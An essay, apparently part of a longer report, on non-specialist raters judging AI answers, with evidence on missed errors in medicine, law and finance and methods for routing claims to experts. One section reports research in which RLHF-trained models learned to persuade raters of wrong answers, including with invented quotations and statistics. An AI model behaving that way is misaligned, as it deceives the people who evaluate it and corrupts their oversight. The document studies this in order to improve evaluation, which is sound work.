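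Letting raters skip single answers can also distort a comparison between two models, because a model that writes in technical language may have more of its answers skipped than one that writes plainly. Suppose both models are wrong 20% of the time. If raters judge every answer from the plain model but skip half of the technical model's answers in the pattern above, the reported error rates will be 20% for the plain model and 10% for the technical one, because fewer raters understood the technical model's answers.

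At the least, a project should publish how many answers its raters skipped, because readers otherwise can't tell how far the true error rate might be from the reported one. If raters skipped half of the answers and found errors in 10% of the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. If they skipped only 5% of the answers, the range would be 9.5% to 14.5%.

### Rate the parts you understand and add a note

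In December 2024, GlobalLogic told its raters that they could no longer skip Gemini prompts for lack of expertise. According to Engadget, which relayed a TechCrunch report on the internal guidance, raters had previously been told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new rule read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field.

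Raters could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the material was harmful and required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology. A rater with no scientific background could have skipped it under the old rule but would now have to rate it.

One contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by "giving it to someone better". The objection would be strong if skipped prompts went to better-qualified people, but neither account establishes that they did. If nobody else rated them, the old rule left a gap like the one in the calculation above, and the new rule replaced that problem with a different one.

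A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood, such as formatting. Google also stressed that ratings cover style and format as well as content. This is a fair defence if the form rates formatting and accuracy separately and lets raters leave accuracy blank. If raters must give one overall score, a neatly formatted answer with the wrong drug dose could score well.

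Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it released that week, which tests whether a model's answers are accurate with respect to the inputs it receives. Testing whether a document supports an answer doesn't replace checking medical advice that a chatbot gives without a source document.

Requiring raters to judge the accuracy of answers they don't understand replaces missing labels with unreliable ones. In the example of the 1,000 medical answers, assume again that raters judge the easier 500 perfectly, but must now also judge the harder 500. The detection and false alarm rates below are invented and apply only to the harder answers.

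| Rule for the harder 500 answers | Marked as wrong | Reported error rate for all 1,000 | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters skip them | none | 10% | 0 |
| Forced rating: 40% detection, 10% false alarms | 95 | 14.5% | 125 |
| Forced rating: 20% detection, 2% false alarms | 37 | 8.7% | 127 |
| Forced rating: 40% detection, 26% false alarms | 151 | 20.1% | 181 |

With 40% detection and 10% false alarms, the reported rate moves closer to the true 20%, but a quarter of the labels on the harder answers are wrong. In the third row, raters mostly trust answers that sound right, and the reported rate is even lower than with skipping. In the last row, the reported rate is almost exactly right, but only because missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel out. More than a third of the labels on the harder answers are wrong, which is more mistakes than raters would have made by marking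 all 500 as correct without reading them.

Which row is closest to real work depends on how many errors generalists detect, a matter for the next section. But even a project that cares only about averages has reason to worry. For a detection rate d, a false alarm rate f and a true error rate e, the share of answers marked as wrong is

f + (d − f) × e

The measured difference between two models' error rates is the true difference multiplied by d − f, where d is the share of errors raters detect and f is the share of correct answers they wrongly flag. If d is 40% and f is 10%, models with true error rates of 30% and 20% on the harder answers would appear to have rates of 19% and 16%. A small project could easily mistake that three-point difference for noise. Adding more raters of the same kind would reduce the noise, but the expected difference would still be three points instead of ten.

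Google's statement that it uses ratings in aggregate is therefore only partly reassuring. Averaging removes random mistakes, but not mistakes that most raters make for the same reason.

The note could solve the problem, depending on how the project uses it. Suppose that raters add a note to each of the 500 harder answers. If analysts ignore the notes, the result is the same as forced rating without notes. If they exclude every answer with a note, the reported rate returns to 10%, and the project has paid for 500 accuracy ratings it didn't use. The project can find out that the rate is 20% only if a qualified person checks those answers or a random sample of them.

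Notes are easier to use when they have a fixed form. A program can count ticks in a box marked "outside my knowledge" and forward those answers, but someone has to read or sort free-text comments first. The Bard raters told Alba that a comments field on each task was their only way to communicate with Google. A warning about a dangerous dose would have gone into that field with any other remarks, and the raters could not know whether anyone would read it.

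### Generalists and specialist work in 2025

Later reports suggest that generalists continued to judge specialist answers. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarizes a September 2025 Guardian article about US raters whom GlobalLogic hired for Google at $16 to $21 an hour. People without special expertise were verifying answers about architecture, astrophysics and medical guidance. One rater described pressure to work faster while she edited text about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She said she imagined someone newly diagnosed searching for that text.

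In November 2025 the Guardian interviewed AI workers who had similar complaints. According to SlashGear, they described medical answers they weren't qualified to assess, unclear instructions and unreasonably short deadlines. The freelance writer who summarised the article had also found the time limits too short for careful work.

These interviews are good evidence that the practice existed at the time, but much weaker evidence of how common it was, because workers with complaints are more likely to speak to a journalist. The interviews also include no error rates. Neither account mentions the option to skip being restored.

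Google's reply in September 2025 was close to its earlier ones. It said that raters provide external feedback that helps measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". Ratings could still affect what users see indirectly, if engineers change a model because of a low score or release it because of a high one.

Some teams also edited and rewrote Gemini responses and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with Google's search results, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays a report by WIRED. An untrained person who rewrites medical advice can add an error as well as miss one. Google's statements about ratings and feedback don't cover what happened to the rewritten text.

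According to allegations in the same report, full-time "super raters" had earned $28 to $32 an hour, but GlobalLogic later hired people through other contractors for $18 to $22. Generalist raters reportedly earned even less, even as their tasks became more complex. Outlook Business also relays an allegation that the raters' work was training an AI system that could replace them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google, since a system that imitates raters would be separate from the models they rate. But if the allegation is true, an automated checker could learn generalists' mistakes.

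### Pass the task to someone qualified

In *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of language models that grade answers, human raters were told to compare each answer with one or more reference answers. Raters who felt they lacked the necessary knowledge were to give a provisional judgment of "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", so that the researchers could review the answer further.

A label such as "maybe correct" is better than a free-text note in two ways. It identifies the answers that need review, and it keeps the rater's best guess, so the researchers can later find out how often such guesses were right. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the "maybe correct" labels, a project might decide to check only a sample of them, but if they confirmed only 60%, it would have good reason to check them all. The quality of the review still depends on the reviewer's expertise, and researchers who know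 how to grade an answer against a reference are not necessarily qualified to judge whether a drug is safe.

In the Japanese benchmark, two people with the same training as the raters settled conflicting labels, which is a second opinion rather than escalation. They could correct a careless reading, but they would not have seen a claim that all three raters had misunderstood in the same way, because those labels would not have conflicted.

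Passing on every difficult answer can be expensive. As with unsettled claims, a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. Suppose that a physician checks 100 of the 500 medical answers that raters skipped and finds errors in 30. The project can combine this with the 10% rate among the rated answers:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

The margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points if the generalists' labels on the easier half are correct. The sample has to be random, because some of the original bias could return if the physician chose which answers to check or skipped those outside their specialty. Sampling estimates the overall rate but doesn't correct the 400 answers the physician never saw, which matters if the project intends to train on those answers or show them to users.

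The instruction also depends on raters admitting what they don't know. Metropolitansky and Larson promised not to penalise doubt, but the Bard raters had less reason to feel safe. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, told Alba that an automated system flagged people for taking too long, which Google disputed. Raters who fear such a flag, or who lose pay by passing a task on, have a reason to guess. Even willing raters can only pass on claims that look difficult to them, and someone who doesn't know that ibuprofen can interact with blood pressure drugs may see no reason to pass on the knee answer.

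## Which errors non-specialist raters miss

The forced-rating examples in the previous section assumed that generalists catch 20% or 40% of the errors in difficult answers. In the experiments described here, people without specialist training caught between 13% and 70% of wrong answers, depending on the kind of error, the time they had and the model that wrote the answers.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

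Rein and colleagues (2023) built *GPQA*, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, partly to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got about 65% of the questions right. Equally skilled people from other subjects got 34%, although they could search the web freely (without AI assistants) and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%. Assuming people guessed at random whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the non-experts worked out about 12% of the questions and the experts about 53%.

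The writers wanted questions that a web search would not settle, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for a claim that is easy to look up, such as a filing deadline. The non-experts also had to find the right answer themselves, rather than judge one that a model had already given and explained. Still, the result is good evidence that time and a search engine can't always replace training.

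Language models have since overtaken both groups. GPT-4 scored about 39% in 2023, and the leading models now score above 90% on the hardest subset of the questions. On questions like these, a generalist who disagrees with the model is usually wrong. The models' remaining errors are rarer and probably harder for a generalist to notice.

Raters also miss errors in everyday text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, hired native English speakers on the crowdwork site Prolific to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models that wrote these texts had hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Since the instructions might also change how many errors a text really contained, the researchers themselves labelled 300 examples for each type of error.

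In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap grew when the text was assertive and shrank when it was cautious. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, while the crowdworkers found more. Hosking and colleagues called their own labels "expert" but admitted that the labels were not strictly unbiased. The researchers were not specialists in the subjects, so the experiment compares crowdworkers with careful readers rather than domain experts.

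Wrong labels can also affect the next model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

Wen and colleagues gave human raters two tasks and compared their verdicts with answer keys that people had prepared without a time limit. In the first task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the one it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on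 their own test cases.

The training made the models hardly any more accurate, but people approved their answers more often and caught fewer of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers caught before RLHF | Wrong answers caught after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements made without a time limit | 59% | 35% |
| Passage questions, public votes on chatbot answers | 53% | 30% |
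| Programming, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

These figures count an undecided rater as having caught the error, so they make raters look slightly better than they were. In the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, which is worse than a coin toss. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the students spent a little longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

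Lack of time explains much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), or perhaps 3,700 words. Reading one would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so the freelancers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues did not compare people with different levels of ability, so their results are better evidence about haste and persuasion than about missing expertise. The programming result is less surprising given that the training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, and people tended to write two or three simple tests of their own.

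### Lay people and physicians judging medical answers

The best-known medical experiment used even older answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from an online health forum. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

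In one part of the study, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them, and said whether each was valid. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If "not valid" counts as a flag, they caught 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the high-accuracy ones. By the formula in the previous section, a ten-point difference between two models' error rates would then appear as less than one point.

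That detection rate may understate how well the raters spot errors. Three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" from physicians were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so some of those answers may have contained no definite error. The physicians may also have been harsh. Those who knew which answers came from an AI system rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know saw no significant difference.

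Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, report much better detection. They showed 115 lay people 15 short chatbot answers, five of them inaccurate, about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. Across all their verdicts, participants rejected the inaccurate answers 58% of the time, accepted them 23% and were otherwise neutral. They rejected accurate answers 14% of the time. The two rejection rates are fairly close to the 60% and 10% assumed for a generalist in the first section.

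The difference between 13% and 58% is probably due largely to the kinds of errors involved. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers about familiar complaints, and decided which answers were inaccurate without consulting a clinician. GPT-3 made its mistakes by accident, on questions as specialised as whether lung surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. Even among the five familiar complaints, the share of people who accepted the inaccurate answer ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for headaches with visual disturbance. A detection rate for "generalists" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the errors.

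Newer models make fewer blatant mistakes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of their 450 judgements. They saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and how urgently the answers told people to seek care, but the lay people rated all three about equally well.

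The physicians and the lay people answered different questions, so we can't conclude that the lay people missed what the physicians saw. The physicians rated medical accuracy and potential harm, among other things, while the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were. An answer can be easy to understand but incomplete, so a project that asks generalists for such ratings shouldn't treat them as a check on accuracy.

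A comparison among physicians comes closer to measuring what specialist training adds. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians judge answers to 70 real drug questions from hospital staff. For each question, the physicians saw one answer from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from a hospital's drug information centre, and noted whether they detected any factual errors.

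| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers flagged | Centre's answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year of experience | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Resident, 4 years of experience | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Clinical pharmacologist, 23 years of experience | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

The specialist flagged the most answers from both ChatGPT and the centre, but the less experienced resident flagged more of ChatGPT's answers than the other resident did. With only one person at each level, these differences could come from the individuals rather than their experience. The study also had no separate answer key, so some of the specialist's extra flags may have been false alarms. All three still preferred the centre's answer for at least 68 of the 70 questions. Picking the better of two answers seems to take less expertise than finding what is wrong with either, at least when the gap in quality is as large as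 it was here.

### Law and finance

There is less evidence about legal answers, and most of it concerns trust. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people said they were more willing to act on advice about traffic, planning and property law from ChatGPT than from UK lawyers. We can't infer from this whether they would have noticed a mistake, and their preference might have been justified if ChatGPT's advice was better.

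*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how language models did on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. An expert committee gave the best model, GPT-4.1, 37 points out of 100 for its written ruling because the legal analysis was deeply flawed. The committee also remarked that such rulings could seem professionally drafted to non-experts. This warning is plausible, coming from people who know what a ruling should contain, but the committee did not test it on non-experts.

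Lay people may also start from a different idea of the law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) discusses an earlier study in which Sommers and Furth-Matzkin asked lay people and legal professionals the same questions about contracts. Lay people tended to think that hidden fees were unfair but that courts would enforce them, while the professionals were more sceptical. Most language models that answered the same questions in the role of ordinary people came closer to the lay answers. A model may answer differently when it acts as a legal adviser, but if its answer matches a rater's mistaken assumption, the rater has no reason to look anything up.

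In finance, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 people's ratings of companies as investments with a financial expert's assessment. The participants played investors with set preferences and discussed several companies with an AI adviser before rating them. The expert had already scored how well the companies matched those preferences. In one part of the study, people reported more satisfaction and emotional trust with an extroverted adviser than with a conscientious one, although the extroverted adviser gave worse advice. These participants were acting as clients, and a rater told to look for errors would probably be more critical.

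### How errors get past a rater

Style has the best experimental support as a cause of missed errors, although the results don't all agree. Recent evidence from financial advice adds to Hosking's experiment with assertive texts. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) presented the same facts, numbers and recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online forum. The 285 participants rated the planner's style higher than the AI style on nine of ten measures, by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They also thought the AI style was more likely to mislead someone.

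So style affects ratings, but an AI style isn't always an advantage. The experiment contained no planted errors, so it doesn't show how many mistakes raters would miss because of a planner's style. Denecke and Gabarron found that a tentative tone made little difference to trust. Their participants thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased the answer, so the tentative versions may not have been tentative enough. Denecke and Gabarron also did not vary tone independently of accuracy, which makes the effect of tone hard to isolate.

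Ease of reading may have a similar effect. Shekar and colleagues' participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI answers and judged fewer of them valid. Some of the doctors' answers had typing errors and clumsy sentences, which may have made sound advice look careless. People also seem to treat awkward wording as a warning sign, which is not much help with a model that rarely writes awkwardly. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), one ChatGPT user reported sometimes recognising an error because it was "a weird way to say it".

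Raters also miss errors that are backed by invented or misleading sources. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The rater accepted the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. The untrained model also made up evidence, but raters more often found it nonsensical or irrelevant. The researchers identified this pattern from raters' comments and did not measure how many errors raters missed because of false evidence alone.

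A generalist can spot an invented quotation by searching for it in the source, which takes seconds and requires no training. Selective quotation is much harder to spot. For the retirement-account claim in the knee answer, a model could quote a real sentence saying that withdrawals for medical bills may escape the penalty, but omit the sentence that limits the amount. A rater who searched for the quotation would find it and might not notice the missing limit.

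Missing caveats are even harder to catch, because the rater has to know what should have been there. Krichevsky and colleagues report that their evaluators sometimes counted omissions as errors, which may explain some of the specialist's extra flags. A separate investigator's list of the most serious faults in the centre's answers included a failure to consider that the blood pressure drug ramipril and potassium together can raise potassium to a dangerous level. Every claim in such an answer may be true, so a rater who labels claims one at a time may find nothing to mark as refuted.

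The idea that generalists miss more omissions than specialists do is an inference, though a reasonable one. Researchers could test it by removing a necessary warning from some answers and seeing how often each group notices. A project could give generalists a specialist's list of the warnings a good answer should contain, so that they only need to look for each one.

Reluctance to admit ignorance is the least well measured of these causes. Shekar and colleagues asked another group of lay people to guess whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. People who overestimate how well they can tell who wrote an answer may also overestimate how well they can spot errors in it, but the experiment didn't test that.

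Payment can make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues paid the programming students according to their verdict and how sure they said they were:

| Stated confidence | Pay if correct | Pay if wrong | Average pay for a pure guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 | $5 |
| Fairly sure | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2 |

A student who had no idea whether a program worked would earn, on average, more than twice as much by claiming certainty as by admitting doubt. The researchers deliberately discouraged noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A rating project with similar incentives would lose the expressions of doubt it needs to decide which answers to recheck.

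People do express doubt when they aren't penalized for it. Denecke and Gabarron's participants chose the neutral option in 19% of their verdicts on inaccurate answers and 11% of those on accurate ones. A project that sent both rejected and neutral answers to a second checker could have caught up to 77% of the inaccurate answers instead of 58%, but it would also have had to recheck a quarter of the accurate ones.

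### Where generalists do well

Generalists need much less expertise when they have a reference answer, as in the RouterWorld study. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers had an official answer and the relevant legal documents when they judged GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They argue that this made specialised legal knowledge unnecessary, and they agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). Few of the studies discussed so far report agreement close to that.

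No lawyer rated the same answers, though, so the two researchers could have made the same mistakes. They also tended to be lenient about missing detail. In 10.8% of cases they accepted an answer that an automated checker had rejected, often because the answer was consistent with the official one but left something out. A lawyer might accept some of these answers and reject others.

This method requires someone to write the reference first. That is practical for a benchmark, where an expert can write one answer that generalists use to judge many models. It is less practical for monitoring a chatbot, where users keep asking new questions.

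Generalists also do well when an error conflicts with common knowledge or with the text in front of them. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected the inaccurate heartburn advice 76.5% of the time. When Hosking and colleagues included texts that answered a different request, crowdworkers rated them below the matching text more than 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers also marked those texts down for factual errors, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a text less accurate. They noticed that something was wrong but couldn't always identify what, which matters for projects that score accuracy separately.

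### From experiments to paid rating

Paid raters may be better or worse at finding errors than the people in these experiments. They judge many answers, so they may learn which claims tend to be false, and their instructions may require them to look for evidence. Each lay participant judged only 10 answers in Shekar and colleagues' study and 15 in Denecke and Gabarron's, and had to say whether they would follow the advice as well as whether it was right. However, Wen and colleagues trained their raters, paid them extra for correct verdicts and gave them the source text, which is more than many rating projects offer. Some of the Bard raters also described a three-minute time limit.

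GPT-3, ChatGPT 3.5 and the small models that Wen and colleagues trained are all obsolete. Better models make fewer errors that a layperson would recognise, so detection rates measured on old answers may be too high for new ones. But newer products can also link to the pages they used, which gives a rater somewhere to start checking. Whether generalists now catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors is unknown, because Afolabi and colleagues used recent models but didn't ask lay people to look for errors.

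Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in ordinary use. A third of Denecke and Gabarron's answers were inaccurate, while about 5% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained a major incorrect claim in OpenAI's 2025 figures. Raters who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Even if they did as well as Denecke and Gabarron's participants, at a 5% error rate about four in five of their flags would be mistaken, slightly more than in the first section's example.

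## How to decide which claims go to an expert

Raters often miss errors without noticing that a claim was difficult, so a project can't rely on them alone to decide which claims to escalate. It needs a trigger, a rule that sends certain claims to a better-qualified checker. The trigger can be based on the claim's subject, the harm it could do if false, the rater's doubts, disagreement between raters, or low confidence from an automated checker (a language model that judges claims).

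### Subject and severity of harm

The simplest rule is to choose claims by subject. Every claim about medicine goes to a clinician and every claim about tax goes to a tax specialist, even if the first rater has no doubts. This wastes experts' time on low-risk claims. "Ibuprofen is sold without a prescription" and "Ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril" would both go to a clinician, but a mistake in the second is far more likely to injure someone.

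The best-known published alternative is in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), written for people who rate search results. Google uses the category "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) for topics that could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. Google used to define the category by a list of subjects, such as health, finance, shopping and news, until it redefined the category by potential harm (Search Engine Land, 2022). The September 2025 edition revised the definitions again, though Google called the changes minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

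A topic can qualify as YMYL because it is dangerous in itself, like violent extremism, or because inaccurate content about it could do harm. Google treats YMYL as a spectrum. When to go to the emergency room is clearly a YMYL topic, how often to replace a toothbrush may be one, and how often to wash jeans is unlikely to be. In doubtful cases, raters ask whether a careful person would turn to experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, and whether even minor inaccuracies could cause it. If most people would be content to ask friends casually, the topic is probably not YMYL.

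These questions can give conflicting answers for the injured knee. Many people would ask a friend which painkiller to take, but a careful person who takes lisinopril would ask a pharmacist. A generalist who doesn't know that some painkillers interact with lisinopril may think only of asking a friend, so even this test requires some knowledge of the subject.

Google also uses the YMYL category to decide how strictly to judge a page, not who should judge it. Page quality raters are supposed to draw on their experience as ordinary web users and to scrutinize pages on YMYL topics more closely. A project that used the category for AI answers would have to add expert review and apply the test to single claims instead of whole topics.

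The decision to send a claim to an expert should depend on how likely the claim is to be wrong as well as how much harm it would do if it were. An error in a standard dose could be deadly, but models nearly always get standard doses right, and experts who spend their time confirming them have less time for claims that are less dangerous but much more often wrong.

### Doubt, disagreement and low confidence

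Raters' doubts are easy to collect, since the form needs only one more column. They are also somewhat informative, since Metropolitansky and Larson found that raters agreed more on claims that nobody had marked as uncertain. But sending claims to an expert only when a rater marks them as uncertain misses those the rater is sure about but gets wrong, and it works badly if raters lose money by admitting doubt.

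Disagreement between raters can show which claims to send to an expert, even when no rater admits to being unsure. Suppose two generalists rate 1,000 claims, 200 of which are false, and each has the 60% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate assumed in the first section. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 240 claims, including 96 false ones, and will both accept only 32 of the false claims.

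Their mistakes may not be independent, though. Perhaps 120 of the false claims are obvious to any generalist, and the other 80 are impossible to recognise without training. Each generalist's detection rate is still 60%, but they never disagree about a false claim, and both accept all 80. A project can't tell from the average detection rate which of these situations it is in.

People may also disagree because a claim is ambiguous or because experts are divided, and one more expert opinion won't settle that. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates disagreement among experts from an automated checker's uncertainty about what experts think. More expert labels can reduce the checker's uncertainty but not the disagreement.

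Lail, of the company Composo AI, also tested whether a language model's stated confidence is useful for deciding which cases to escalate. The model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out. When the description gave no information about the die, the model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When the description said little more than that the die was weighted, its confidence averaged 0.4. Its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Escalating the low-confidence cases worked no better than choosing cases at random.

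*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found similar evidence using a more realistic test than dice, in which GPT-4 predicted which of two texts people would prefer. When a correct prediction was compared with an incorrect one, GPT-4 had stated higher confidence in the correct one only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

How certain a claim sounds is no better a guide to whether it should go to an expert. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* compared automated scores for 15,000 AI-written paragraphs on scientific topics and found practically no correlation between the certainty of the language and the accuracy of the content.

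### Assigning claims by expertise from the start

A project can also match claims to qualified raters before anyone has judged them, as the study of scientific topics did to check its automated scores. The researchers started with 500 topics in each of five fields and used topic filters to narrow four of the fields to subjects their raters knew:

| Field | Topics kept | Number out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
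| Life sciences | Medicine | 250 |
| Engineering | Materials science | 251 |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | Natural language processing | 50 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | Psychology, sociology or political science | 240 |
| Arts and humanities | No filter | 500 |

The researchers then chose ten topics per field and gave each field's claims to two volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in that field. Five of the ten volunteers had a master's degree and two had a doctorate. The researchers concede that this expertise may not have been enough for highly specialised topics.

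Agreement on whether the evidence supported a claim was highest in the life sciences (Cohen's kappa of 0.57) and lowest in the arts and humanities (0.06), the one field without a filter. Close matching may explain the difference, but facts in the humanities may also be harder to agree on. No unmatched raters judged the same claims, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

Researchers can choose topics to suit their raters, but a company that monitors a chatbot can't ignore nine tenths of the questions about physics and mathematics. It would have to hire more kinds of experts or leave some claims to generalists. It would also have to assign each claim separately, since the knee answer alone needs a clinician, an employment lawyer and a tax specialist.

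Early assignment doesn't depend on a generalist noticing a problem, but it means experts also have to judge the easy claims. It makes most sense for groups of claims that the project would escalate almost every time, because a generalist's first rating adds little.

### When a check is worth the fee

Whether to escalate a claim that a generalist has accepted depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the accepted claim is false
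- d, the expert's detection rate
- L, the harm in dollars if the error stands
- c, the expert's fee for the check

The expert finds an error with probability p × d, and correcting it avoids a harm of L. The expected saving is therefore p × d × L, and escalation pays when

p × d × L > c

The value of p depends on how common errors were to begin with and how well the generalist checks. If b is the share of false claims before rating, s is the generalist's detection rate and f is the generalist's false alarm rate, then

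p = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

With the first section's figures, b is 20%, s is 60% and f is 10%. The generalist wrongly accepts 8% of all claims and rightly accepts 72%, so p = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. If the expert catches 90% of errors and charges $15, escalation pays when L exceeds 15 / (0.10 × 0.90), or about $167.

This break-even point is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

| Situation | p | Escalation pays above |
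|---|---|---|
| Figures from the first section | 10% | $167 |
| Only 5% of claims are false before rating | 2.3% | $729 |
| Generalists as weak as Shekar and colleagues' lay people (13% detection, 5% false alarms) | 18.6% | $89 |
| The expert catches only half of the errors that generalists miss | 10% | $300 |

The last row matters because the rule assumes that generalists and experts make mistakes independently. If some errors are hard for everyone, the errors that remain after a first rating are harder than average, and an expert who catches 90% of all errors will catch a smaller share of these. A project should therefore measure d on claims that generalists have already accepted.

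The rule also assumes that someone can estimate the harm in dollars. L has to include the chance that anyone acts on the claim, so if one reader in a hundred would act on it and lose $20,000, L is $200. For a claim about a drug, the loss could be a damaged kidney, and any dollar value will be open to dispute. A project may prefer to set a maximum acceptable risk for such claims. In monitoring, the user has usually read the answer before the expert does, so L should include only the harm that a correction can still prevent.

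Finally, the rule treats wrong rejections as free. If the expert wrongly rejects a share g of true claims, and each such mistake costs W because a user loses correct advice, escalation pays when

p × d × L − (1 − p) × g × W > c

If g is 5% and W is $50, the break-even point rises from $167 to about $192. The difference would be much larger if the rejected claim were a warning that someone needed to see.

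### When expert hours are fixed

Many projects have a set number of expert hours, and more claims may pass the cost rule than the experts can check. Each claim then competes with the others for time, so the project should rank them by expected saving per minute:

p × d × L / t

where t is the number of minutes the check would take. The experts work down the list until the time runs out.

Ranking by harm alone can give a much worse result. A physician might have one hour to check two kinds of claims, each with a 10% chance of being false. A false claim of the first kind would cause $3,000 of harm and take 30 minutes to check, while one of the second kind would cause $1,000 of harm and take 5 minutes. If checking catches 90% of false claims, checking two claims of the first kind prevents $540 of harm on average, while checking twelve of the second kind prevents $1,080.

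Each profession needs its own list, because a lawyer with a free hour can't use it to check a drug claim. The ranking also depends heavily on p, which may be little more than a guess for a single claim. The methods below are meant to improve that guess.

### A calibrated confidence threshold

Jung and colleagues don't take an automated checker's confidence at face value. They use a set of human labels to find out how confident the checker must be before its choices are reliable enough. The checker in their experiments predicts which of two texts people prefer, and the method works as follows:

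1. Collect a calibration set, typically 500 pairs with human preferences, and record the checker's choice and confidence for each pair.
2. Set the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.
3. Start with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the checker disagrees with people on the pairs that reach it.
4. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for the chance that this sample was a lucky one.
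5. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds α.
6. Accept the checker's choice on new pairs that reach the final threshold, and pass the others on.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At one threshold, 100 pairs qualify and the checker disagrees with people on 4. The upper limit is about 7.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 200 pairs qualify and the checker disagrees on 15. The observed rate is 7.5%, but the upper limit is about 10.5%, so the project has to keep the stricter threshold.

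The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the checker disagrees with people on at most a fraction α of the pairs it accepts. In tests on summaries with a 90% agreement target, it accepted 56% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. Using GPT-4's confidence without adjustment accepted 90% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of runs.

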